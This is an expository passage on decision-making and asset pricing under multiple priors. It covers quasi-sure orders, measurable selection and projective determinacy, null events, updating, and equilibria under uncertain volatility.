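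They call a market *viable* if there is a group of agents such that no agent prefers a trade that costs nothing to not trading, and for each payoff that is positive in the common order, some agent strictly prefers it to zero. The agents' preferences must also be convex and satisfy a continuity condition.

A viable market has no arbitrage. Suppose a trade that costs nothing is at least as good in the common order as some positive payoff R. An agent who strictly prefers R to zero would then also strictly prefer the trade to zero, but in a viable market she is content not to trade. Conversely, Burzoni and colleagues prove that a market is viable if it satisfies a slightly stronger condition than no arbitrage, which also excludes sequences of trades that come arbitrarily close to an arbitrage. One can then explain its prices as the equilibrium of an economy.

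Under one prior, a market is viable exactly when an equivalent martingale measure exists, but under the quasi-sure order one measure may not be enough. In the example with two ranges, uncountably many prices each have positive probability under some prior, and no single measure can give all of them positive probability. Burzoni and colleagues therefore use a *sublinear* expectation, under which the value of a sum is at most the sum of the values. The largest expected payoff over all martingale measures in 𝒬 is such an expectation. It gives a positive value to every payoff that is quasi-surely nonnegative and not quasi-surely zero, even though each measure gives some of these payoffs a value of zero.

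The choice of order also determines what an efficient market implies for returns. If people rank payoffs by their expected values under one prior, all assets must have the same expected return under that prior. With the almost-sure order, expected returns need only be equal under some equivalent measure, which allows for risk premiums. The quasi-sure order for a nondominated set restricts returns even less, so Burzoni and colleagues conclude that more patterns of returns are compatible with an efficient market.

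This view still requires agreement, because agents whose sets of priors have different polar events also have different quasi-sure orders. Burzoni and colleagues show how to build a common order from the payoffs that every agent considers negligible. The more the agents disagree, the fewer such payoffs there are and the closer the common order comes to the pointwise one.

### Measurable choices and the sets of priors they allow

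In a market with several periods, the trader needs a hedge for every price history, and there can be uncountably many histories. The one-period theorem guarantees that a hedge exists at each one. To combine the hedges into a strategy, she must choose them so that the number of shares is a measurable function of the history. Otherwise, the gains would not be random variables and would not have expected values under the priors.

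By the *Jankov–von Neumann theorem*, if the pairs of a history and an acceptable action form an analytic set, there is a *universally measurable* function (one measurable for the universal completion) that picks an acceptable action at each history where one exists. Taking suprema over martingale measures also keeps upper semianalytic functions upper semianalytic. The same operation can turn a Borel function into one that is not Borel, because the projection of a Borel set need not be Borel, as Mikhail Suslin discovered in 1917.

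The proof assumes that the pairs (ω, P) with P ∈ 𝒫ₜ(ω) form an analytic set, which restricts how the priors can depend on the past. Suppose a modeller uses a fixed law P₁ for the next step after histories in a set A, and a different law P₂ after all others. The pairs form an analytic set only if A and its complement are both analytic, and A is then Borel by a theorem of Suslin. If she instead allows all mixtures of P₁ and P₂ on A and only P₁ elsewhere, A must still be analytic, but its complement need not be.

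A modeller can therefore add priors on an analytic set of histories, but not always on its complement. This can matter if she widens her set of priors when no parameter value of her old model fits the past. The set of histories that some parameter value fits is the projection of the set of pairs of a parameter value and a history it fits. If the set of pairs is Borel, its projection is analytic but may not be Borel, and she wants to add priors on the complement of that projection. In most concrete models these sets are Borel and the problem does not arise, but a general theorem has to exclude the cases where it does.

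The same limitation affects the proof. To choose a hedge, Bouchard and Nutz have to subtract today's superhedging value from tomorrow's, but the difference between two upper semianalytic functions need not be upper semianalytic. They therefore use a larger class of functions for this step.

*Projective functions* (Carassus and Ferhoune, 2025) uses a class of sets that avoids the asymmetry. A set is *projective* if it can be obtained from Borel sets by finitely many projections and complements. Carassus and Ferhoune prove in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, that sums, differences, products and compositions of projective functions are projective.

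Those axioms are not enough for the rest of the argument. Kurt Gödel announced in 1938 that some model of set theory contains a projective set that is not Lebesgue measurable. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that all projective sets are measurable in another model, so ZFC does not determine whether every projective set has a probability. Azriel Levy showed in 1965 that ZFC does not guarantee projective choices from projective sets either.

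Carassus and Ferhoune add the axiom of *projective determinacy*. Consider a game in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a given set. The axiom states that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever this set is projective. Donald Martin proved the same statement for Borel sets from the standard axioms in 1975. Projective determinacy implies that every projective set is universally measurable and that one can make projective choices from projective sets.

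With this axiom, Carassus and Ferhoune show that integrating a projective function gives another projective function, and that one can choose nearly optimal actions projectively. The backward calculation of a superhedging price uses these operations. A modeller can then let her priors depend on the past through projections, complements and differences without checking after each step that the result is still analytic. Limits still need care, because a countable union of projective sets may not be projective if the sets require more and more projections and complements.

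These theorems are more general, but they assume projective determinacy, an axiom that ZFC cannot prove. Martin and John Steel derived it from the existence of enough *Woodin cardinals*, a kind of very large infinite number, and set theorists know of no contradiction that follows from assuming these exist. Carassus and Ferhoune quote the set theorist W. Hugh Woodin, who calls projective determinacy "the correct axiom for the projective sets". A reader who does not accept the axiom can still use the theorem of Bouchard and Nutz, which needs only ZFC but requires the priors to be analytic.

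Burzoni and Maggis avoid measurable selection. They treat the payoffs that a trader can cover with no initial capital as a set in a space of random variables, and impose no structure on the priors. In general, they assume that this set is closed under a form of quasi-sure convergence, and obtain sequences of measures that get closer to being martingale measures. For every nonpolar event, there is such a sequence along which the event's probability is bounded away from zero. In discrete time, the closure property follows from their no-arbitrage condition, but they need further assumptions to turn the approximate martingale measures into exact ones.

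## Null events when choices are guided by several priors

A trader who superhedges needs to know only which events are polar. Most decisions also depend on how likely the other events are. Economists model them as choices between *acts*, functions that assign a consequence to every outcome. Under *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, a decision maker with utility function u gives an act f the value

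V(f) = inf { E_P[u(f)] : P in 𝒫 }.

### What she can ignore

Leonard Savage defined null events in 1954 through choices alone. *Classical Subjective Expected Utility* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2012) restates his definition: an event E is null if changing an act on E never makes the act better or worse. Such an event is called *Savage-null*.

Under maxmin expected utility, the Savage-null events are exactly the polar events. If E is polar, two acts that agree outside E have the same expected utility under every prior, and so the same value. If E is not polar, its upper probability c(E) is positive. An act that always gives a consequence with utility 1 has value 1. Changing the act to give a consequence with utility 0 on E lowers its value to 1 − c(E), so E is not Savage-null.

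The proof uses a bet against E because a bet on E may not show that E matters. Suppose there are two priors, with P(E) = 0 and Q(E) = 0.3, and let utility equal the payoff. A bet that pays 1 on E has expected values 0 and 0.3, so it is worth the lower value, 0, the same as no bet. A bet that pays 1 outside E has expected values 1 and 0.7, so it is worth 0.7. A sure payment of 1 is worth 1, so the decision maker would give up as much as 0.3 to avoid losing the payment on E.

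The result also holds for a decision maker who takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. It fails in the *smooth ambiguity* model, which values an act at

∫ φ(E_P[u(f)]) dμ(P),

where μ is a probability measure on the set of priors and φ is an increasing function. The Savage-null events are then those that are null under μ-almost every prior. If volatility is constant and μ spreads its value uniformly over [0.1, 0.2], the event "volatility is exactly 0.15" is Savage-null, although it has probability one under one of the priors. A single measure, the average of the priors under μ, determines what she can ignore.

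### A condition that makes all priors equivalent

*Mutual Absolute Continuity of Multiple Priors* (Epstein and Marinacci, 2007) characterises maxmin decision makers whose priors are all equivalent. Its behavioural condition is related to one that David Kreps introduced in 1979 for choices between menus. Kreps required that if adding some options to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first does not help either. *Ordinal notions of submodularity* (Chambers and Echenique, 2008) treats Kreps's requirement as a form of submodularity, the mathematical version of diminishing returns.

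Applied to bets, Kreps's idea becomes the condition that if a bet on A ∪ E is no better than a bet on A, then a bet on A ∪ B ∪ E is no better than a bet on A ∪ B, for every event B. If every event has a prior that gives it the lowest probability, this condition holds exactly when all the priors are equivalent.

1. Let the priors be equivalent, and suppose that adding E to A does not improve the bet. We can assume that A and E are disjoint. Let P be the prior that gives A ∪ E the lowest probability. Then P(A) + P(E) equals the lowest probability of A, which is at most P(A), so P(E) = 0. By equivalence E is polar, and adding it to any bet changes nothing.
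2. Now let P(E) = 0 and Q(E) > 0. Take A to be the empty event and B the complement of E. A bet on E is worth 0, like a bet on the empty event. But adding E to B raises the value of the bet from at most 1 − Q(E) to 1, so the condition fails.

The assumption about lowest probabilities matters. All normal laws with variance 1 are equivalent, but if the mean can be any number, the infimum of their probabilities for the interval [0, 1] is 0, and no prior attains it. A bet on the interval is then worth 0, even though a bet against it is worth only about 0.62.

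In *Monotone continuous multiple priors*, Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and colleagues (2005) identify the behaviour behind this assumption. They show that Kenneth Arrow's *monotone continuity* axiom corresponds to a weakly compact set of countably additive priors. Roughly, the axiom requires that when a sequence of events shrinks to the empty event, changing an act on an event far enough along the sequence never reverses a strict preference. This form of compactness is stronger than the one defined using continuous functions, because every sequence of priors in the set must have a subsequence along which the probability of every event converges.

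Monotone continuity rules out even ambiguity about a constant volatility. Let Aₙ be the event that the volatility lies strictly between 0.1 and 0.1 + 1/n. These events shrink to the empty event, but each has upper probability 1, so a bet that pays 1 unless Aₙ occurs is worth 0 for every n. Under monotone continuity, the bet would have to be better than a sure payment of 0.5 for large enough n.

More generally, monotone continuity implies that 𝒫 is dominated. Under the axiom, the upper probability c(Eₙ) tends to zero whenever the events Eₙ decrease to the empty event. Suppose that for some ε > 0, whatever finite list of priors we take, an event can have arbitrarily small probability under every prior in the list and still have probability above ε under another prior in 𝒫. We can then choose priors P₁, P₂, ... and events A₁, A₂, ... in turn, such that Aₙ has probability below 2⁻ⁿ under P₁,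 ..., Pₙ but above ε under Pₙ₊₁. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the event A that infinitely many of the Aₙ occur is null under every prior in the sequence. The events (Aₙ ∪ Aₙ₊₁ ∪ ...) \ A therefore have upper probabilities above ε, but they decrease to the empty event, which contradicts the axiom. So for each of ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., there is a finite list for which this cannot happen, and a mixture of all the priors in these lists dominates 𝒫.

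Whether the condition on bets is compelling depends on how one views hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, with between 0 and 60 black balls, bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0, but a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3. Adding black to an empty bet therefore adds no value, but adding it to a bet on yellow raises the value from 0 to 2/3. This violates the condition, but it seems reasonable because the two colours hedge each other, and a preference for such hedges is central to ambiguity aversion.

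If she knew that the urn held at least one ball of each colour, a bet on black would be worth 1/90 and the condition would hold, while her other choices would hardly change. With finitely many outcomes, the condition is therefore a mild restriction, and its main appeal is convenience. It is much more restrictive when volatility is uncertain. A set of equivalent priors is dominated, but the set of priors in that case is not, so no adjustment can make the priors equivalent and keep the same polar events.

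### Unanimity rules

Truman Bewley proposed comparing acts under every prior instead of only the worst one. As Alon and Lehrer (2012) state the criterion in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, f is at least as good as g if and only if E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every P in 𝒫. If the priors disagree about which act is better, the decision maker does not rank the two acts.

The Savage-null events are again the polar ones, but now both a bet on E and a bet against E show that E matters. The table uses the same two priors, with P(E) = 0 and Q(E) = 0.3.

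| Choice | Expected values under P and Q | Maxmin | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on E, or nothing | (0, 0.3) or (0, 0) | indifferent | prefers the bet |
| 1 outside E, or 1 for sure | (1, 0.7) or (1, 1) | prefers the sure payment | prefers the sure payment |
| 1 on E, or 0.1 for sure | (0, 0.3) or (0.1, 0.1) | prefers the sure payment | no ranking |

Alon and Lehrer apply unanimity to events instead of acts, so that A is at least as likely as B if its probability is at least as high under every prior. They characterise the incomplete likelihood relations that can be represented this way. Any set of priors can appear if there are finitely many states, but if there are infinitely many, the priors must agree on which events are null. This agreement must also be uniform, meaning that an event that is sufficiently unlikely under one prior is unlikely under all of them.

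This agreement comes from an assumption that the state space is rich, similar to one of Savage's. It does not follow from unanimity, which makes sense for singular priors too. Savage assumed that if A is more likely than B, the space can be divided into finitely many pieces such that A is still more likely than the union of B with any one piece. If P(E) = 0 and Q(E) = 0.3, then E is more likely than the empty event, since no prior disagrees and Q makes the comparison strict. Savage's assumption would then give a finite division into pieces that are each less likely than E. Every piece would have probability zero under P, which is impossible because together the pieces cover the whole space.

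Other assumptions allow singular priors. Alon and Lehrer describe a theorem by Klaus Nehring that requires every event to split into two parts that are equally likely under every prior. A countable family of atomless, pairwise singular priors meets this requirement, because one can halve the event separately on each prior's carrying set and join the halves. Alon and Lehrer consider the requirement too strong, since all priors must then assign the same probabilities to a rich collection of events. Their own theorem avoids this but requires all priors to have the same null events, so neither theorem covers every set of priors on an infinite space.

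### Updating on an event that some priors exclude

By Bayes' rule, the probability of A after learning E is P(A ∩ E)/P(E), which is undefined if P(E) = 0. Under a single prior, this problem arises only for events that the decision maker considered negligible. With several priors, it can also arise for an event that affected her choices.

Suppose someone draws a black ball from Ellsberg's urn, returns it and draws again. If the urn holds k black balls, the first draw had probability k/90 of being black, so the prior with k = 0 has no conditional law given that result. Kovach (2021) studies a family of updating rules that use a threshold, which may depend on the event, to select the priors that made the observation likely enough, and then apply Bayes' rule only to those priors. The table shows three cases.

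| Rule | Numbers of black balls kept | Probability that the second ball is black |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian updating, leaving out k = 0 | 1 to 60 | 1/90 to 2/3 |
| Partial Bayesian updating with threshold 1/3 | 30 to 60 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Maximum likelihood updating | 60 | 2/3 |

Kovach shows that partial Bayesian updating includes the other two rules as extreme cases. All the rows leave out k = 0, so the missing conditional law is not a problem here. At least one prior remains after updating on any nonpolar event.

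In continuous time, leaving out such priors does not solve the problem. By time t, the decision maker has observed a whole path, which typically has probability zero under every prior. The conditional expectation of a payoff under P is a function of that path, but it is defined only up to a P-null event. For example, take the laws L and H, with constant volatilities 0.1 and 0.2, and the payoff B₁². At time 1/2, its conditional expectation is B_{1/2}² + 0.005 under L and B_{1/2}² + 0.02 under H. Since L gives probability zero to the paths whose volatility has been 0.2, one can change the formula for L to 1,000 on all of them. The larger of the two conditional expectations is then 1,000 on those paths, for no economic reason. Epstein and Ji point out that taking the supremum over separately conditioned priors fails for this reason.

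If an event is null under one prior P but not under another prior Q, a cautious decision maker would refuse a bet whose outcome is sufficiently bad if the event occurs. The event therefore affects what she does today, so a sophisticated plan has to specify what she will do if it occurs rather than leave this open.

Updating can undermine plans even if every conditional law exists. Suppose a decision maker values bets by their worst case, and one ball is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, which has 30 red balls, k black balls and 60 − k yellow balls, with k unknown. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 to her, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3. If she learns that the ball is not yellow, full Bayesian updating makes the probability of black k/(30 + k), which can be 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. She now prefers the bet on red, although the two bets would have paid the same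 on yellow. Her preference reverses because the worst k for "red or yellow" was 60, and the worst k for black is 0.

### Conditional laws for every path

Epstein and Ji avoid dividing by zero by specifying conditional beliefs from the start. Each hypothesis θ gives a drift and a volatility at every time along every path, including paths that the resulting prior P^θ makes impossible. To condition on a path ω up to time t, they keep that part of the path fixed and solve the equation for the process from t onwards. The law of the solution agrees with the ordinary conditional law of P^θ wherever P^θ determines one. The set of these laws over all hypotheses, written 𝒫ₜ^ω, is the decision maker's set of priors after that history.

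Let volatility lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2, with no drift, and suppose that it has been 0.1 up to time 1/2. The prior with constant volatility 0.2 excludes such a path, but its hypothesis still implies volatility 0.2 from then on. The highest conditional expectation of B₁² is therefore B_{1/2}² + 0.02 on this path, as on any other.

Epstein and Ji compare this with the theory of games played over time, where theorists specify a player's beliefs at every point of the game, even points she did not expect to reach. The approach assumes that she never changes her mind about which continuations are possible after a given history. The model does not let her reconsider all her hypotheses after seeing an event she had thought almost inconceivable.

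It also restricts how the investor learns. The set of possible drifts and volatilities must vary continuously with the past path. Two paths count as close if they never differ by much, but they can still have very different quadratic variation, so the bounds on future volatility cannot in general depend on the exact quadratic variation so far. They can depend smoothly on a finite number of observed returns, which is closer to the data an investor has.

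For bounded, uniformly continuous payoffs, the conditional upper expectation at ω is the supremum of the expected value over 𝒫ₜ^ω. Epstein and Ji extend this definition to quasi-continuous payoffs whose large values contribute little to the expected value under any prior. They prove that taking the upper expectation at a later date and then at an earlier one gives the same result as taking it directly at the earlier date. This fails for Ellsberg's urn, because the same number k applies on every branch. In Epstein and Ji's model, a hypothesis can follow different rules after different histories, so the worst case on one branch does not constrain the worst case on another.

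With discount rate β, the utility at time t of a consumption process c is

Vₜ(c) = inf E_P[ ∫ e^(−β(s−t)) u(c_s) ds ],

where the integral runs from t to T and the infimum is over the priors that apply after the observed history. Epstein and Ji allow a more general dependence on future utility and prove that a unique utility process exists. Utility is also recursive. For any later date τ, one can replace everything after τ by the discounted value of V_τ. They treat two consumption processes as the same if, under every prior, these almost surely agree at almost all times.

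In one of their examples, the logarithm of consumption is a driftless process with volatility between 0.1 and 0.2, and u(c) = c^α/α with α < 1. Starting from consumption of 1, the expected utility of consumption at time t under a constant volatility σ is

exp(α²σ²t/2)/α.

For α = −1 and t = 10, this is −1.05 at volatility 0.1 and −1.22 at 0.2, so high volatility is the worst case. For α = 1/2, it is 2.03 at 0.1 and 2.10 at 0.2, so low volatility is the worst case. Both utility functions are risk averse, but volatility here raises average consumption while leaving the median at 1. With α = 1/2, the higher average outweighs the added risk.

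For α = −1, the worst prior has constant volatility 0.2, so it gives probability zero to every history with volatility 0.1. The decision maker's utility after such a history is still well defined, because the hypothesis behind the worst prior applies there too.

Recursive utility gives a weak form of dynamic consistency. If c′ and c are the same up to time t, and Vₜ(c′) ≥ Vₜ(c) quasi-surely, then V₀(c′) ≥ V₀(c). Economists usually also require a strict version, in which c′ must be strictly better today if it will be strictly better on a non-negligible event. Epstein and Ji show that the strict version can fail. Suppose c′ gives more than c after t if the average squared volatility up to t has been below 0.03, and is otherwise equal to c. The worst prior for c has volatility 0.2, so under that prior the extra consumption almost surely never arrives. The value of c′ today is at most its expected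 utility under that prior, which equals the value of c, so c′ and c have the same value today. A decision maker may therefore choose c and regret it if volatility turns out to be low.

This regret comes from the same asymmetry as in the bet on E, which a maxmin decision maker valued at zero in advance but which pays 1 if E occurs. She could avoid regret there by breaking ties with the unanimity rule, which ranks the bet above no bet. Epstein and Ji expect that, under suitable conditions, at least one initially optimal plan will remain optimal, but they prove no general theorem.

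### When the data reveal the prior

Disagreement among priors about which events are null can complicate choice and updating. But it is useful in models where the data eventually reveal the true law, because it gives a decision maker's beliefs about the priors an observable meaning.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study a decision maker who knows that the true law belongs to 𝒫 and values acts by

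V(f) = ∫ E_P[u(f)] dμ(P).

Here μ assigns weights to the priors in 𝒫. An observer who knows only the decision maker's bets on events can recover the average law P_μ, which gives an event A the probability ∫P(A) dμ(P). For finitely many atomless priors, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an observer who also knows 𝒫 can recover the weights if and only if the priors are linearly independent. (They call the members of 𝒫 models and μ the prior.)

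Bets on a single coin toss do not determine a decision maker's weights on the priors. If the probability of heads may be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, equal weights on 0.4 and 0.6 lead to the same bets as certainty about 0.5. With an infinite sequence of tosses, the weight on 0.4 is the probability her bets imply for a long-run share of heads of 0.4. The same argument works for any finite family of pairwise singular priors P₁, ..., Pₙ with disjoint carrying sets Cᵢ, since P_μ(Cᵢ) equals the weight on Pᵢ.

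Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that collections of laws for independent, identically distributed observations and collections of Markov chains have this property. They also prove that the decision maker eventually behaves like someone who knows the true law. For example, if the decision maker starts with equal weights on a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 1/3, seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses raises the weight on the fair coin to 0.997.

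Attitudes to ambiguity make beliefs harder to recover from choices. Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo (2011), in *Relevance and Symmetry*, give the example of a decision maker who values a bet by a weighted average of its lowest expected utility over a set of priors and its expected utility under one fixed prior. If an event's probability ranges from 1/4 to 3/4 over the set and is 1/2 under the fixed prior, then with equal weights her choices reveal trade-offs only from 3/8 to 5/8. Different weights would change this range even if her information stayed the same.

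Klibanoff and colleagues look only at whether an event ever affects a decision maker's choices, which they assume tastes alone cannot change. In general this reveals little about her priors, because many sets of priors have the same polar events. It reveals much more if she regards a sequence of experiments as interchangeable, so that only laws with independent, identically distributed observations matter. If there are finitely many possible laws, the event that the long-run frequencies match a given law is nonpolar exactly when that law is in her set, so the polar events determine the set of priors.

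Tommaso Denti and Luciano Pomatto used a similar idea in their 2022 axiomatic foundation for the smooth ambiguity model. They require the priors to be *identifiable*, meaning that some function of the outcome almost surely equals the true prior, whichever prior that is. The priors must therefore have disjoint carrying sets, which is a stronger condition than pairwise singularity. The uniform law and the point masses on [0, 1], for example, are pairwise singular but do not have disjoint carrying sets. With identifiable priors, a bet on the function's value is a bet on the prior, so choices can reveal the weights μ separately from the attitude φ.

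These bets are observable only in an idealised sense, because no finite number of tosses can settle a bet on a long-run frequency. The approach also requires the future to follow the same law as the past, which Epstein and Ji do not assume.

### Equilibrium under uncertain volatility

Ambiguity about volatility also limits what people can achieve by trading. In an *Arrow–Debreu equilibrium*, people do all their trading at the start, with a market for every contingent payoff, while in a *Radner equilibrium* they trade a few long-lived assets over time. Under one prior, if d independent Brownian motions generate all information, continuous trading in a riskless asset and d suitable risky ones can produce the same consumption as an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium.

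Riedel and Beissner (2018), in *Non-Implementability of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria by Continuous Trading under Knightian Uncertainty*, show that continuous trading usually cannot implement an Arrow-Debreu equilibrium when volatility is uncertain. Their agents share the same set of priors, have maxmin expected utility and consume only at the final date T. To make implementation as easy as possible, they assume that total endowment has the same distribution under every prior.

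If total endowment is a constant, any efficient allocation gives each agent quasi-surely constant consumption. Suppose agent i's consumption cᵢ were not quasi-surely constant. Then it varies under some prior or under an average of two priors. (The average is needed if, for example, consumption depends only on a constant volatility.) Call this law R, and give every agent her expected consumption under R. Total consumption is unchanged. By strict concavity, an agent whose consumption varied under R is now better off, and the others are no worse off.

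To carry out the trades of an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium, agent i must obtain the payoff ξᵢ = ψ(cᵢ − eᵢ), where ψ is the price of consumption at time T, cᵢ is her equilibrium consumption and eᵢ is her endowment. Riedel and Beissner prove that continuous trading can produce these payoffs if and only if each ξᵢ has the same expected value under every prior. They call such payoffs *mean ambiguity-free*.

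Necessity holds because the risky asset's price B in the basic model is a martingale under every prior. An agent who starts with nothing and holds θₜ units at time t gains ∫θₜ dBₜ, which has expected value zero under every prior. Trading therefore cannot produce a payoff whose expected value depends on volatility. Conversely, a representation theorem for uncertain volatility shows that any payoff equals its highest expected value plus a trading gain, minus a nonnegative surplus like the one a superhedging seller may keep. The surplus is zero quasi-surely exactly when the payoff is mean ambiguity-free.

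In their example, T = 1, two agents have logarithmic utility, and their endowments are

e₁ = min(exp(B₁), 1) and e₂ = 1 − e₁.

The endowments can reach or approach zero, which the general assumptions exclude, but replacing e₁ by 1/4 + e₁/2 would not affect the argument. In equilibrium, each agent exchanges her uncertain endowment for a constant. With constant volatility σ, the expected value of e₁ is exp(σ²/2)N(−σ) + 1/2, where N is the standard normal distribution function. This is 0.962 for σ = 0.1 and 0.929 for σ = 0.2. If agent 1 receives 0.962, her net trade has mean 0 under L but 0.033 under H, so no trading strategy can deliver it.

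Adding a contract that pays the quadratic variation of the path would make it possible to replicate the payoff B₁², which equals 2∫Bₜ dBₜ plus the quadratic variation. A fixed holding of the contract would not replicate e₁, because that would require the mean of e₁ to be linear in σ². At σ = 0.15 the mean is 0.9454, but a straight line in σ² between the values at 0.1 and 0.2 would give 0.9486.

Some endowments do allow implementation. Let e₁ = 1/2 + B_τ, where τ is the first time B reaches 1/4 or −1/4, or time 1 if that comes first. This endowment has mean 1/2 under every prior, and agent 1 can insure herself completely by selling one unit of the asset short until τ. But Riedel and Beissner prove that, with constant total endowment, the economies where implementation fails are *prevalent*, an infinite-dimensional counterpart of having full volume. Mean ambiguity-free payoffs form a proper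 linear subspace, and a typical endowment lies outside it.

Uncertainty about drift alone does not restrict trading to mean ambiguity-free payoffs, because trading gains can then have a nonzero mean under some priors. For example, if volatility is known to be 1, then B₁² − 1 = 2∫Bₜ dBₜ holds almost surely under Wiener measure, and hence under every equivalent law. Trading therefore produces the payoff B₁² − 1, even though its mean is μ² under a constant drift μ and so depends on the prior.

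Equivalent priors can still prevent trade if prices reflect ambiguity. In *Knight-Walras Equilibria*, Beißner and Riedel (2016) study an economy with finitely many states in which every prior gives every state positive probability. The price of a payoff is the highest expected value, over the priors, of the payoff weighted by state prices. Each agent's net trade must have a price of at most zero, so its weighted expected value is at most zero under every prior. Net trades sum to zero across agents, so these expected values must all be exactly zero.

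Suppose there are two states, and the probability of one of them may be anything from 0.49 to 0.51. Only the zero payoff has mean zero under all these priors. If one agent owns 0.9 units in the first state and 0.1 in the second, and the other owns the reverse, then there is no trade in equilibrium, although exchanging 0.4 units in each state would fully insure both.
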